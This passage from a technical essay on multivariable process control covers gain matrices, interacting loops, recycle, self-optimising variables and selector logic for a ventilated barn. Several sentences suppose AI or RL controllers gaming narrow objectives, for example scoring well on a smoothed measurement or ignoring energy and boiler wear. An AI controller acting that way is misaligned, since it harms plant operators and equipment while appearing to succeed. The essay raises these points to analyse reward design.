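$$\bar\sigma = \max_{\Delta u \neq 0} \frac{\lVert G\,\Delta u\rVert}{\lVert \Delta u\rVert}, \qquad \underline\sigma = \min_{\Delta u \neq 0} \frac{\lVert G\,\Delta u\rVert}{\lVert \Delta u\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squares. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, writes the matrix as $G = U\Sigma V^T$. The columns of $V$ are the directions of the moves, the columns of $U$ are the directions in which the outputs respond, and $\Sigma$ contains the gains that connect them. For the column, the largest gain is 197.2, when reflux and boilup change by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. The smallest is 1.39, when they change together. Their ratio, the condition number, is 141.7.

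The textbook compares such a plant to a shopping trolley with fixed wheels. Pushing it sideways takes a lot of force, and if the trolley isn't pointing quite where the shopper assumed, part of that force sends it shooting forwards. Small actuator errors have the same effect in the column. Suppose a controller commands equal increases in reflux and boilup to make both products purer, but the reflux rises by 20 per cent more than commanded and the boilup by 20 per cent less. For a commanded increase of one unit, the top product changes by $1.2 \times 87.8 - 0.8 \times 86.4 = 36.2$ instead of 1.4. The bottom product changes by 42.2 instead of −1.4, so it becomes less pure instead of purer.

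Skogestad, Morari and Doyle (1988) simulated these errors with a simplified model of the column in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants*. The controller used the inverse of the gain matrix to calculate its moves, which worked almost perfectly when the actuators carried them out accurately. The researchers then changed the target for the top product by one unit and left the target for the bottom product alone. With the 20 per cent errors, both products moved by about six units before they settled. When the controller set the flow of top product directly instead of the reflux, errors of the same size did little harm, because an error in the boilup no longer changed how much product left at each end.

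A direction that hardly affects the product purities can greatly affect variables outside the matrix. According to the same gains, raising reflux and boilup together by 10 per cent of the feed rate would change each product by about 0.14 percentage points. The reboiler would need about 3 per cent more heat, and the condenser at the top would have to remove that extra heat. An AI controller whose objective doesn't include energy could make such moves for a tiny gain in purity.

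### What the gains depend on

The size of a gain depends on its units. In the barn's matrix, −25 looks much larger than −0.23, but the first is in parts per million and the second in degrees. *Multivariable Feedback Control* recommends dividing each variable by its largest expected or desired value. In the barn, the divisor could be the variable's permitted range. The 25 ppm is then about 4 per cent of the range between outdoor air and the limit, and the 0.23 °C is 1.5 per cent of the range between 5 and 20 °C. Scaling ammonia this way requires first deciding how much of it is acceptable.

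Singular values depend on the units used, unlike relative gains. The second Tennessee Eastman exercise scales the pressures first by 3000 kPa and then by 600 kPa, and this change multiplies their gains by five. The exercise estimates how many loops are practical by counting the singular values that are more than a fiftieth of the largest, so the choice of scale can change the estimate.

Gains also change with the operating point. When the barn's airflow falls from 20,000 to 10,000 m³/h, the fan's gains for carbon dioxide and ammonia quadruple. An engineer who used the gains at 20,000 m³/h to predict the effect of halving the airflow would expect ammonia to rise by 1.5 mg/m³, half the true increase. In Skogestad's barn, changing the fan speed by one percentage point changes carbon dioxide by 10.5 ppm when the fan runs at half speed. At −30 °C outdoors, the fan slows to about 12 per cent, and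 the same change in speed changes carbon dioxide by about 160 ppm, according to his formula. In the distillation column, the relative gain fell from 35.1 to 7.5 when Skogestad and Morari raised the share of the feed that leaves as top product from 50 to 55.5 per cent.

The size and sign of the test step affect the measured gain. *Steady State Gain Calculation* compares steps of up to 5 per cent and takes the average of the gains from a 0.01 per cent increase and a 0.01 per cent decrease as the most accurate estimate. Steps this small suit a simulation, but measurement noise in a real plant would probably hide their effects.

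A gain also depends on what the other controllers are doing. *Properly Control Multivariable Processes* (Chemical Processing, 2016) describes a simulated plant that mixes hot air into a waste gas at two points to stop acid from condensing. With all the controllers on manual, opening the damper at the second point takes hot air from the first, which cools the gas there, and draws more fresh air through the furnace, which cools the hot air. The furnace's fuel valve affects the gas temperature more when an operator fixes the fresh-air damper than when the air flow follows the fuel. An engineer who lists a valve's gains therefore has to record which loops were in automatic at the time. The list still gives only the final changes, which some variables may take hours to reach.

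## How effects spread through feedback loops and connected equipment

In Skogestad's barn, gas concentrations respond to the fan with a time constant of $V/q$, the volume of air in the barn divided by the airflow. The barn holds 3,000 m³ of air and the fan delivers 0.1 to 15 m³ per second, so the time constant is 200 seconds at full speed and more than eight hours at the lowest speed. While the concentrations are still changing, other control loops respond to the first changes and pass them on to other equipment.

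### Late, slow and reversed responses

If the fan in the illustrative barn slows from 20,000 to 10,000 m³/h, ammonia eventually rises from 3 to 6 mg/m³. The barn holds 3,000 m³ of air, so the time constant is 18 minutes, and ammonia reaches only 3.7 mg/m³ after five minutes. Even if the objective included ammonia, judging the controller five minutes after each action would capture less than a quarter of the increase.

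Dead time is the interval between an action and the first sign of its effect. If a pump adds acid to a pipe 60 metres upstream of the pH sensor, water flowing at 1 metre per second takes a minute to carry the acid to the sensor. A controller that does not account for this delay keeps adding acid for the whole minute. Control Global's *The unrecognized challenges of process control* lists other sources of dead time, including valves that do not respond to small changes in the command, signal filters and the interval between a controller's calculations. Filters can also hide a change. The column describes a conference speaker who had smoothed a measurement so heavily that its chart looked excellent after a disturbance, although the actual error was "horrendous". An AI controller rewarded on the smoothed measurement would get a high score even though its control was just as poor.

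Drift can take weeks or months, as when deposits foul heat exchangers or catalysts lose their activity. Control Global classes both as disturbances, but a controller can speed them up. Suppose that running a reactor hotter raises output by 3 per cent at once but makes the catalyst lose an extra 1 per cent of its activity each month. If output is proportional to activity, then after about three months the hotter reactor produces less than it would have at the old temperature.

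An RL agent may never learn this, because its discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If the agent acts every five minutes and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward one day later counts for 6 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward one month later for practically nothing. With $\gamma$ at 0.9999, the one-month figure rises to 42 per cent, but the agent then has to work out which of that month's more than 8,000 actions wore out the catalyst.

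In an inverse response, a variable first moves in the opposite direction to its final change. For example, adding steam to a reboiler at the base of a distillation column first raises the liquid level, because the extra bubbles make the liquid swell, and then lowers it as more liquid boils away. McMillan notes that this inverse response prevents tight control of the level. Suppose the bubbles raise the level by 2 cm almost immediately and boiling then lowers it by 1 cm a minute. A controller judged after one minute would learn that steam raises the level. It would then add steam when the level was low, which would empty the reboiler faster.

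### When other loops respond

An action also has indirect effects, because other controllers correct some of the changes it causes. To calculate them, Skogestad and Larsson (1998), in *A review of plantwide control*, divide the variables into two groups. Let $y_2$ be the variables that existing loops hold at their set points by adjusting $u_2$, and $y_1$ the variables that no loop holds. The AI controller adjusts $u_1$. For small changes,

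$$y_1 = G_{11}u_1 + G_{12}u_2, \qquad y_2 = G_{21}u_1 + G_{22}u_2$$

If the loops keep $y_2$ from changing, the same substitution as for the relative gain gives

$$y_1 = \left(G_{11} - G_{12}G_{22}^{-1}G_{21}\right)u_1$$

The expression in brackets is the effective gain. Its first term is the direct effect of the action, and its second is the effect of the other loops' corrections. The formula applies only if $G_{22}$ has an inverse, meaning the existing loops can control their variables independently, and only once those loops have had time to respond.

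In the barn, the indirect effect can reverse the sign. Suppose a PID loop uses the fan to hold the temperature, while an AI controller sets the power of a gas heater that burns its fuel inside the barn. Each extra kilowatt adds 6 ppm of carbon dioxide directly, an invented figure. The other gains come from the illustrative gain matrix at an airflow of 20,000 m³/h. The effective gain for carbon dioxide is

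$$6 - \frac{(-25)(0.13)}{-0.23} \approx -8 \text{ ppm per kilowatt}$$

An extra kilowatt from the gas heater would warm the barn by 0.13 °C, so the PID loop increases the airflow by about 570 m³/h to prevent it. The extra air removes more carbon dioxide than the heater adds, so burning more gas lowers the carbon dioxide concentration. The extra air also lowers ammonia by 0.085 mg/m³, although the heater has no direct effect on ammonia.

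On a very cold night, the fan may already be running at its minimum, say 5,000 m³/h, with the barn still below its set point. Extra heat then leaves the fan speed unchanged, and each extra kilowatt raises carbon dioxide by 24 ppm. An AI controller trained on milder nights would have learned that burning more gas lowers carbon dioxide. If it burned more gas for that purpose on a very cold night, the carbon dioxide level would rise.

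Closing a loop can also create an inverse response, in which a variable first moves in the opposite direction to its final change. *Multivariable Feedback Control* includes a model in which raising $u_1$ by one unit raises $y_1$ by 1 if $u_2$ stays fixed. If a second loop adjusts $u_2$ to hold $y_2$ constant, the final change in $y_1$ is $1 - 4 \times 1/2 = -1$. Under perfect control of $y_2$, the model's equations show $y_1$ rising by 0.1 before it falls. Similarly, the gas heater raises carbon dioxide in the barn until the barn has warmed enough for the fan to speed up.

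Disturbances spread through other loops in the same way. If the outdoor air cools by 1 °C while the fan runs at a fixed speed, the barn also cools by 1 °C and ammonia stays the same. If the fan instead keeps the barn's temperature constant, it slows down, and ammonia rises by about 0.65 mg/m³.

### How tight control moves variability

Holding the barn temperature steadier makes the airflow more variable. Control engineers describe this as a transfer of variability from the controlled variable, temperature, to the manipulated one, airflow. According to Control Global, tighter control shifts more of the disturbance into the manipulated variable.

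Suppose a steam heater warms 10 kg of water per second, and the temperature of the incoming water swings 3 °C above and below its average. To keep the outlet temperature constant, the controller has to raise and lower the heat by 126 kW, or about 220 kg of steam an hour. The operator's chart then shows a flat outlet temperature, but the boiler has to follow every swing. In a cooler, the swings would pass to the cooling water. If the controller instead adjusts the flow to the next unit, the swings pass to that unit.

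The purpose of control is often to move variability from the product to equipment that can absorb it, such as a boiler. But if an AI controller's objective includes only the outlet temperature, the controller can improve its score by making ever larger and faster changes to the steam flow, regardless of the effect on the boiler.

The transfer also makes a plant's records misleading. When the fan holds the barn's temperature, the records show large changes in fan speed but hardly any in temperature. A model fitted only to those two variables could wrongly indicate that the fan has little effect on temperature. Deliberate changes to a set point can reveal the fan's effect while the loop is working, but ordinary operating records may contain few such changes. According to a Control Global column, developers of AI systems do not commonly plan experiments to supply them. The column recommends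 tests with the controller switched off, though it overstates the problem by calling methods that identify a process from closed-loop operation "inherently flawed".

### Routes between units

Skogestad and Larsson note that plants have become more interconnected as designers recycle more material, reuse more heat and store less between units. Even a simple row of units passes disturbances along, because each one must process what the previous one sends.

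#### Storage tanks

A tank between two units can absorb a surge if its level is allowed to vary. Suppose the flow into a tank rises from 100 to 120 m³/h for half an hour. If the outflow stays at 100 m³/h, the tank takes up the extra 10 m³ and the flow to the next unit doesn't change. A controller that holds the level constant has to raise the outflow to 120 m³/h, which passes on the whole surge. An AI controller rewarded for a steady level would therefore keep the tank from absorbing surges.

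A well-mixed tank also smooths changes in concentration, but only fast ones. For a swing of period $p$ and a tank with time constant $\tau$, the fraction of the swing that gets through is $1/\sqrt{1+(2\pi\tau/p)^2}$. A tank with a time constant of one hour reduces an hourly swing to 16 per cent of its original size, but a daily swing only to 97 per cent.

#### Material recycle

Many reactors convert only part of their feed, so a separator returns the rest to the reactor. Luyben called attention to the "snowball" effect in such plants, in which a small increase in feed causes a very large increase in recycle. The arithmetic follows from a simple model in Skogestad and Larsson's review. The reactor converts material at a rate $kzM$, where $M$ is the amount of material in the reactor, $z$ the unreacted fraction and $k$ a rate constant. In steady state, this has to equal the fresh feed $F$, so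 $z = F/(kM)$. If the separator works perfectly and returns all the unreacted material, the recycle flow is

$$R = \frac{Fz}{1-z} = \frac{F^2}{kM-F}$$

The table uses an invented reactor that could convert at most 125 moles per second ($kM = 125$).

| Fresh feed (mol/s) | Unreacted fraction | Recycle (mol/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 400 |
| 105 | 0.84 | 551 |
| 110 | 0.88 | 807 |
| 120 | 0.96 | 2,880 |

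Raising the feed by 10 per cent doubles the recycle flow. The plant makes 10 per cent more product, but the flow through the separator rises from 500 to 917 moles per second. An AI controller whose reward counts production but not the separator's energy use would not be penalised for the extra flow.

Luyben's remedy is to fix one flow in the recycle loop and let the amount in the reactor vary. McMillan gives similar advice. If the recycle stays at 400 moles per second, a feed of 110 requires 12 per cent more material in the reactor, so the reactor needs spare room. Skogestad and Larsson object that for liquids it is usually better to keep that room filled. With the extra 12 per cent always in the reactor, a feed of 100 would need a recycle of only 248 moles per second instead of 400. In their view, the snowball effect occurs because the reactor is too small for its feed, which is a design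 problem. For gases, holding more material means a higher pressure and more compression, so a fixed recycle flow may be cheaper. They report that ammonia plants use such schemes.

Recycle also slows the plant's response. In the example, if the separator returns material instantly, the composition in the reactor takes five times as long to settle as it would if the same flow passed through once, because unreacted material keeps coming back. Recycle can also cause inverse responses and instability. Denn and Lavie (*Dynamics of plants with recycle*, 1982) and several later groups proposed ways to quantify its effects.

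Impurities that do not react can accumulate in the loop, so operators continuously remove, or purge, a small part of the recycled gas. Suppose 0.1 moles of an inert gas enter each second and can leave only in the purge. With a purge of 2 moles per second, the inert gas builds up to 5 per cent of the recycled gas. A controller that halves the purge to save reactants raises this to 10 per cent. If the loop contains 36,000 moles of gas, the inert gas builds up with a time constant of ten hours, while the saving begins immediately.

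#### Heat integration and shared utilities

Heat integration means using heat from one stream to warm another. For example, the hot product of a reactor may preheat its feed. This saves fuel, but it also returns temperature disturbances to the reactor. Suppose each extra degree at the reactor's outlet warms the feed by 0.6 °C, and each extra degree in the feed raises the outlet by 1.25 °C, because the reaction speeds up and releases more heat. A disturbance that warms the feed by 1 °C then returns as another 0.75 °C, then 0.56 °C, and so on. The feed ends up 4 °C warmer and the outlet 5 °C warmer. If each extra degree in the feed returned as a full degree or more, the temperatures would keep rising.

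Units that exchange no material can still affect each other through a header, the main pipe that supplies several users with steam or cooling water. If a reactor's controller opens its cooling-water valve and the pressure available to the other users falls by 10 per cent, the flow through their valves falls by about 5 per cent. Their controllers open those valves further, which lowers the pressure again. In McMillan's column, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky recommends looking for mechanical remedies first, such as pressure regulators or a higher pressure in a gas header.

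### The hot-air damper

The waste-gas plant described by Chemical Processing shows how one adjustment spreads through a chain of controllers. A furnace heats fresh air, and two dampers mix it into the waste gas, one before the filters and the other before the scrubbers. In the original design, each controller adjusts the nearest damper or valve. When an operator raises the temperature set point at the scrubbers, the controllers respond in turn:

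1. The scrubber temperature controller opens its hot-air damper.
2. Less hot air reaches the filters, so the controller there opens the other damper.
3. The pressure of the hot air falls, and the pressure controller lets in more fresh air.
4. The extra fresh air cools the hot-air supply, so a fourth controller sends more fuel to the furnace.

In the simulation, the damper changes the temperature at the scrubbers almost at once by mixing in hot air. This response is short-lived because the hot-air supply then changes temperature at the slower pace of the furnace. A heat balance shows that, with a constant fuel supply, moving hot air from the filters to the scrubbers hardly changes the final temperature at the scrubbers. Only the fuel valve has a large lasting effect. An AI controller judged on the first minute would choose the damper, whose effect on fuel use would appear later, in another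 loop.

In the article's solution, the scrubber temperature controller adjusts the fuel, and the fresh air follows automatically. The pressure controller moves both hot-air dampers together, while the filter temperature controller moves them in opposite directions. In the simulation, both temperatures quickly followed set-point changes of 5 °C. The loops still affected each other, but not enough to cause trouble. The simulated plant's dimensions are invented, so the results show the mechanism but not how often it causes problems in industry.

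### Controllers that upset each other

Two controllers that each work well alone can oscillate together. Russ Rhinehart, another contributor to McMillan's column, gives the example of a shower in which one controller adjusts the hot water to hold the temperature and another adjusts the cold water to hold the total flow. If the water gets too cool, the first controller adds hot water, which makes the flow too high. The second cuts the cold water, which makes the shower too hot. The first then cuts the hot water, and the flow falls too low. If both controllers respond strongly, the swings can grow. McMillan calls this path through both controllers a hidden loop because it has no controller of its own to tune.

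*Multivariable Feedback Control* gives a numerical example with two control loops. Each manipulated variable changes its own controlled variable by 1 per unit. The first also changes the second controlled variable by 5, and the second changes the first controlled variable by −1. Each loop settles smoothly when it operates alone, the first with a time constant of 5 and the second with a time constant of 1. When both operate, the gain of the first loop rises from 1 to $1 + 5 \times 1 = 6$, and the simulated plant oscillates strongly. Slowing the first loop to a time constant of about 22 removes the oscillation. If the second manipulated variable changed the first controlled variable by more than 0.2 instead of by −1, the two loops would be unstable together at any speed.

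Suppose an AI controller replaces the first loop after training in a simulator where the second manipulated variable never moves. It learns moves that suit a gain of 1, but in the plant the second loop is working, so each move has six times the expected final effect. Testing the AI controller and the PID loop separately would reveal no fault in either. Training with the PID loop in operation would help, but the learned moves could become unsuitable again if an engineer retuned that loop or an operator switched it to manual. The same problem can arise between two advanced controllers. Skogestad and Larsson observe that unless one MPC system runs the whole plant, engineers still have to consider how the separate MPC systems interact.

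A learned controller might even come to depend on a hidden loop. In the textbook's example, two people, one in Britain and one in Norway, each adjust the heating in their own office according to the temperature in the other's. The arrangement works, though poorly, if the controllers are carefully tuned and one acts in the reverse direction. An AI controller could arrive at a similar arrangement by trial and error, because the reward depends only on the temperatures, not on how they are achieved. If the other controller then stopped, the AI would be adjusting a heater that no longer affected the temperature it was trying to control.

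## How engineers choose which variables to control

Before engineers tune any loop, they decide which variables the controllers should hold and which valves should hold them. That decision determines how one action spreads through a plant. In 1973 the chemical engineer Alan Foss wrote that the central unresolved issue in his field was which variables to measure, which inputs to manipulate and how to link the two. He suspected that the answer would take a genius. In his 2000 paper on plantwide control, Skogestad began by asking which variables the controllers should hold at set points. (Published quotations of Foss differ on whether he asked this as well.) Skogestad looks for variables that, when held constant, keep the running cost close to its minimum. He starts by counting how many variables engineers are free to choose.

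### Degrees of freedom

A distillation column with two products has five inputs that a controller can adjust: the reflux, the boilup, the two product flows and the condenser cooling. The controller needs two of them to keep the liquid levels in the condenser and reboiler within bounds, though these levels don't affect the operating cost once the column has settled. It uses a third to hold the pressure at a given value. For a given feed, that leaves two degrees of freedom, or independent choices that affect the operating cost. Skogestad describes them as the boilup and the flow of top product, though reflux and boilup would work equally well.

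Subtracting the number of levels from the number of valves does not always give the number of degrees of freedom. The level in a liquid-phase reactor affects how much material reacts, and therefore the cost, so it is not subtracted. A heat exchanger with a bypass on each side has two valves but only one degree of freedom, because in the long run both valves change only the amount of heat transferred. The barn has two degrees of freedom, the fan and the heater.

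### Active constraints

Suppose the column's top product is the valuable one and energy is cheap. The most profitable boilup is then the highest the column can take, because more vapour recovers more of the light liquid that would otherwise leave at the bottom. The most profitable purity is the lowest the customer accepts, because any heavier liquid in the top product sells at the top product's price. Both limits are therefore active constraints. If the controllers hold the boilup at its maximum and the purity at its minimum, no degrees of freedom remain. The loss, which is the actual cost minus the lowest cost achievable under the same disturbance, is zero as long as the same two limits stay active.

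Engineers control active constraints first. *Control structure selection and plantwide control* (Skogestad, 2013) gives the example of driving between two cities in the shortest time. In a fast car the active constraint is the speed limit, and in an old car it is the engine's full power. Full power needs no controller, because the driver can keep the pedal on the floor. Keeping to the speed limit takes a speedometer and cruise control, and since neither is perfect, the driver has to aim a little below the limit.

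Engineers call this margin back-off, and it costs money. In his 2000 paper, Skogestad studies a column that separates propylene from propane and must deliver propylene at least 99.5 per cent pure. With a feed of 1 kmol per minute, making the propylene 99.6 per cent pure loses about $0.09 a minute, or some $47,000 a year.

The active constraints can change with conditions. If the propylene column can boil up at most 20 kmol of vapour per minute, the best way to run it depends on how much feed is available:

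| Available feed (kmol/min) | Best operation |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.27 | Take all the feed; keep boilup at 15.7 times the feed |
| 1.27 to 1.57 | Take all the feed; hold boilup at its maximum |
| Above 1.57 | Hold boilup at its maximum; refuse the extra feed |

In the middle range of feed rates, more propylene leaves with the bottom product as the feed increases, because the column cannot boil any harder. Above 1.57 kmol per minute, extra feed would lose money, since the bottom product is worth less than the feed it came from. The control system therefore has to change which variables it controls as well as their set points.

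### Self-optimising control

If degrees of freedom remain after the active constraints are controlled, their best values usually change with every disturbance. An optimiser could recalculate them each time. Skogestad instead looks for a variable that can be kept at a constant set point with acceptable loss, which he calls self-optimising control. A baker does this by keeping the oven temperature and baking time at the values in the cookbook. Morari and colleagues formulated the basic idea in 1980 but did not consider measurement errors.

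Two errors cause a loss under a constant set point. The set-point error is the gap between the set point and the value that would be best under the present disturbance. The implementation error is the gap between the variable's actual value and its set point, which comes from inaccurate measurement or poor control. To keep both errors and their consequences small, Skogestad lists four requirements for a controlled variable:

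1. Its best value hardly changes when disturbances occur.
2. It is easy to measure and control accurately.
3. It responds strongly to the manipulated variable, so that an error in it corresponds to only a small error in the valve or fan setting.
4. If there are several controlled variables, they are not closely correlated.

A marathon runner's heart rate meets the first three requirements. Disturbances have little effect on the best rate, a watch can measure the actual rate, and the actual rate rises quickly with effort. Carbon dioxide and ammonia would fail the fourth requirement as a pair, because the fan raises or lowers both together.

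In the propylene column, one degree of freedom remains after a controller holds the top purity. Skogestad accepts a loss of up to $0.04 a minute, about $20,000 a year. He rejects drawing off a fixed share of the feed as top product, because when the propylene content of the feed falls from 65 to 50 per cent, there is not enough propylene to meet the set point. Holding the bottom composition constant gives small losses but requires an expensive analyser and a second composition loop that would interfere with the first. He recommends holding the ratio of reflux to feed constant, which loses less than $0.01 a minute when the feed changes. However, a 20 per cent error in measuring the ratio would cost about $0.12 a minute.

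### A worked example

Skogestad shows how the requirements can conflict in an example with one manipulated variable $u$ and one disturbance $d$. The cost is $(u-d)^2$, so the best choice is always $u = d$, and the lowest possible cost is zero. The controller cannot see $d$, which normally equals 0 but can be anywhere between −1 and 1. It can measure one of three quantities:

$$c_1 = 0.1(u-d), \qquad c_2 = 20u, \qquad c_3 = 10u-5d$$

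Each measurement has an error $n$ between -1 and 1. All three quantities are 0 at the normal optimum, so each has a set point of 0. Because of the error, the controller brings the chosen quantity to $n$ instead of 0.

If it controls $c_1$, then $0.1(u-d) = n$, so $u - d = 10n$ and the loss is $(10n)^2$, at worst 100. If it controls $c_2$, then $u = 0.05n$ and the loss is $(0.05n-d)^2$, at worst $1.05^2 \approx 1.10$. If it controls $c_3$, then $u = 0.1n + 0.5d$ and the loss is $(0.1n-0.5d)^2$, at worst $0.6^2 = 0.36$.

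| Controlled variable | Best value when $d = 1$ | Gain from $u$ | Worst loss, disturbance only | Worst loss, measurement error only | Worst loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1(u-d)$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $20u$ | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.0025 | 1.10 |
| $10u-5d$ | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

$c_1$ is by far the worst choice, even though its optimal value never changes, because it responds so weakly to $u$ that a small measurement error lets $u$ drift far from its optimum. The best choice is $c_3$, although it has neither the steadiest optimal value nor the strongest response to $u$.

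A shortcut that gives the same ranking is to divide each variable's gain by the sum of how far its best value moves and how large its measurement error can be. The results are $0.1/1 = 0.1$, $20/21 = 0.95$ and $10/6 = 1.67$, and the largest is the best. With several controlled variables, the shortcut can mislead because it treats their errors as independent when they often are not, according to Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala's 2017 survey *Self-Optimizing Control*.

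### Combining measurements

A controlled variable need not be a single measurement. If the controller in the example can measure both $c_2$ and $c_3$, it can control

$$c_2 - 4c_3 = 20u - 40u + 20d = -20(u-d)$$

The optimal value of this combination is constant, like that of $c_1$, but its gain is 200 times that of $c_1$. If both measurements are wrong by up to 1, the combination is wrong by up to 5. Then $u$ is at most 0.25 from its optimum, and the loss is at most 0.06, a sixth of the maximum loss when controlling $c_3$ alone.

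The weights come from what Jäschke and colleagues call the null-space method. The engineer uses a model to calculate how the best value of each measurement changes with each disturbance and collects the results in a matrix $F$. If a combination $c = Hy$ of the measurements $y$ satisfies $HF = 0$, disturbances don't change its best value. In the example, the best values of $c_2$ and $c_3$ move by 20 and 5, and $1 \times 20 - 4 \times 5 = 0$. The method needs at least as many independent measurements as there are free manipulated variables and disturbances together. It ignores measurement noise, though later versions include it. It can also produce a useless combination. If the plant also had a measurement equal to $u$, for example, $c_2 - 20u$ would satisfy the condition but would be zero whatever the controller did.

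All this requires a model, but the survey also describes two methods that use plant data instead. The first fits a quadratic formula for the running cost to historical measurements and takes the gains from step tests on the plant. The data should come from many non-optimal operating points and must include the cost at each. The second uses data only from periods when the plant ran optimally and looks for combinations of measurements that hardly changed. It does not need cost data, but engineers must know which periods were optimal. Variables found by either method can handle only disturbances that occurred in the data.

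Jäschke and colleagues list dozens of simulated applications of self-optimising control but knew of only one experimental study, of a laboratory cooling system. Plants do use self-optimising variables, such as constant flow ratios, but engineers still choose most of them by experience.

### Dominant variables and partial control

Experienced engineers often begin with the variables that seem to govern everything else, such as the temperature in a reactor. Arbel, Rinard and Shinnar called these dominant variables in a 1996 study of a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In partial control, the controllers hold the dominant variables steady, which keeps the quantities that operators care about acceptable without separate control loops for those quantities. In the barn, the carbon dioxide limit also keeps ammonia acceptable, as long as the number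 of cows and the state of the floor do not change.

Skogestad objects that nobody has defined dominant variables mathematically or given a procedure for finding them. He uses a simulated reactor to show how intuition can fail. Raw material A turns into the desired product B, which then decays into C. If the liquid leaves the reactor too soon, little B forms, and if it stays too long, much of the B decays. The aim is to maximise the percentage of B by adjusting the amount of liquid, and Skogestad accepts an average loss of half a percentage point.

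When the feed contains some C, the best policy is to hold the residence time constant, which loses 0.10 points on average over six disturbances and errors. Holding the concentration of A constant loses 0.52. When the feed contains some B instead of C, the order is almost reversed. Holding the concentration of A then loses 0.18, and holding the residence time loses 0.81. Skogestad finds no easy physical explanation for this and concludes that engineers should calculate the loss.

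Evaluating every candidate set is a lot of work. There are 749,398 ways to choose five controlled variables from the 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman plant, and each set needs a simulation for every disturbance. Engineers therefore have to shorten the list first, using intuition or a quick approximate method.

For the fast loops at the bottom of the hierarchy, Skogestad's 2013 chapter proposes a criterion that doesn't depend on the economic cost. It measures how far disturbances push the state of the whole plant away from normal:

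$$J_2 = \lVert Wx \rVert$$

where $x$ contains the deviations of the plant's internal variables and $W$ the weight of each. Suppose this drift is 110 with no loops, 0.2 with one and 0.02 with two, and anything below about 1 is acceptable. One loop is then enough. A variable that is missing from the economic cost can still count here, provided that it is in the model and somebody gives it a weight. If an engineer added ammonia to the barn's state, for example, this criterion would favour loops that keep it steady.

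### Priorities in the barn

With only a fan, the controller has three constraints to respect, one on carbon dioxide and two on temperature, but it can hold the barn at only one of these limits at a time. Skogestad gives each constraint its own PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term, and connects the three with selectors. A selector is a simple logic element that passes on the largest or the smallest of the signals it receives. If a faster fan helps to satisfy a constraint, its controller goes to a MAX selector, and if a slower fan helps, to a MIN selector. When no constraint is active, the fan runs at a desired speed of 50 per cent. The result is

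$$u = \max\left(\min(50\%,\ u_{\text{cold}}),\ u_{\text{CO}_2},\ u_{\text{hot}}\right)$$

where $u_{\text{cold}}$, $u_{\text{CO}_2}$ and $u_{\text{hot}}$ are the fan speeds that the three controllers calculate.

The order of the selectors matters when constraints conflict, because the last selector overrides the earlier ones. In Skogestad's model, when it is −10 °C outdoors, keeping the barn at 5 °C requires a fan speed of about 18 per cent, but keeping carbon dioxide at 1,000 ppm requires 46 per cent. With the MAX selector last, the fan runs at 46 per cent and the barn cools to about −2 °C. With the MIN selector last, the barn would stay at 5 °C and carbon dioxide would rise to about 1,870 ppm. Neither design includes ammonia, which would be about 2.5 times as high in the warmer barn if the floor released it at a constant rate.

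In the version with a heater, the fan has a longer list of priorities. A limit of 3000 ppm, above which the cows become ill, comes first, followed by a lower minimum of 0 °C, the 1000 ppm limit, the 5 °C minimum and the desired speed of 50 per cent. The heater switches on only at 4 °C, because slowing the fan is cheaper. The table gives the steady states that Skogestad calculated. Its last column adds ammonia, again assuming a constant release.

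| Outdoors (°C) | Barn (°C) | Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Fan (%) | Heater (%) | Ammonia (multiple of its level at 0 °C outdoors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 950 | 50.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −5 | 4.0 | 1000 | 45.6 | 25.7 | 1.1 |
| −10 | 2.6 | 1000 | 45.6 | 100 | 1.1 |
| −20 | 0.0 | 1492 | 24.4 | 100 | 2.0 |
| −30 | 0.0 | 2487 | 12.3 | 100 | 3.9 |
| −40 | −6.4 | 3000 | 9.7 | 100 | 4.9 |

In every row, two quantities sit at a limit or set point, one for each degree of freedom. At −10 °C, carbon dioxide is at its limit and the heater is at its maximum, so the temperature has to drift. The selectors switch back automatically when the weather improves.

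In the workshop slides *PID is the future of Advanced Control*, Skogestad (2026) adds that the fan should not expose the cows to too much draught or noise. No instrument measures draught or noise, and the design accounts for them only through the desired fan speed of 50 per cent, which has the lowest priority. When it is 15 °C outdoors, the fan runs at 77 per cent to keep the barn at 20 °C, so the cows get more draught than desired.

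### Selectors and reward functions

A designer who trains an RL agent for the barn also has to decide which target to miss on a cold night, but usually does so by setting weights in the reward. Suppose the reward for the fan-only barn subtracts one point for each degree below 5 °C and one point for each 100 ppm of carbon dioxide above 1000. At −10 °C outdoors, the best steady fan speed in Skogestad's model is then 38 per cent, which leaves the barn at −1 °C with 1,114 ppm of carbon dioxide. If the designer doubles the penalty for cold, the best speed drops to 18 per cent, a jump few people could have predicted from the weights alone. The barn is then at 5 °C, with carbon dioxide at about 1,870 ppm.

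The selectors do not weigh degrees against parts per million. The fan-only design never relaxes the carbon dioxide limit, however cold the barn gets. This makes the priorities easy to read and dispute, but it is crude. A farmer might gladly accept 1,050 ppm to spare the cows several degrees of frost, and a weighted reward can express that preference. The heater version comes closer to such a compromise because it has two limits for each variable.

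The two approaches also use the running cost differently. In Skogestad's procedure, an engineer uses the cost beforehand to choose the controlled variables, and the controllers then only keep those variables at their set points. One of his rules is never to control the cost itself, because a set point below the lowest achievable cost cannot be reached and one above it usually corresponds to more than one operating point. An RL agent does not break this rule, because it tries to improve its reward without a fixed target. But its training may lead it to hold variables that nobody selected, and an engineer has to infer these from its behaviour, whereas the selector design's diagram shows which variables are controlled.

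The engineer's procedure also requires listing the disturbances and calculating the best operation under each. A reward designer could do the same, and doing so would have revealed the jump to 1,870 ppm before training began. However, neither method adds a term that the engineer or designer left out.

### One central optimiser or several simple layers

If the running cost is known, a single controller could in principle collect every measurement and calculate every move to minimise it. Engineers call one form of this economic MPC, and Skogestad accepts that it is the best solution in theory. Selectors pair each constraint with one actuator, so they may stop enforcing a constraint that a central controller could have met by also using another actuator. He also concedes in the 2013 chapter that a network of simple elements can become hard for anyone but its designer to understand, and that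 many companies prefer MPC because its design is more systematic and easier to modify.

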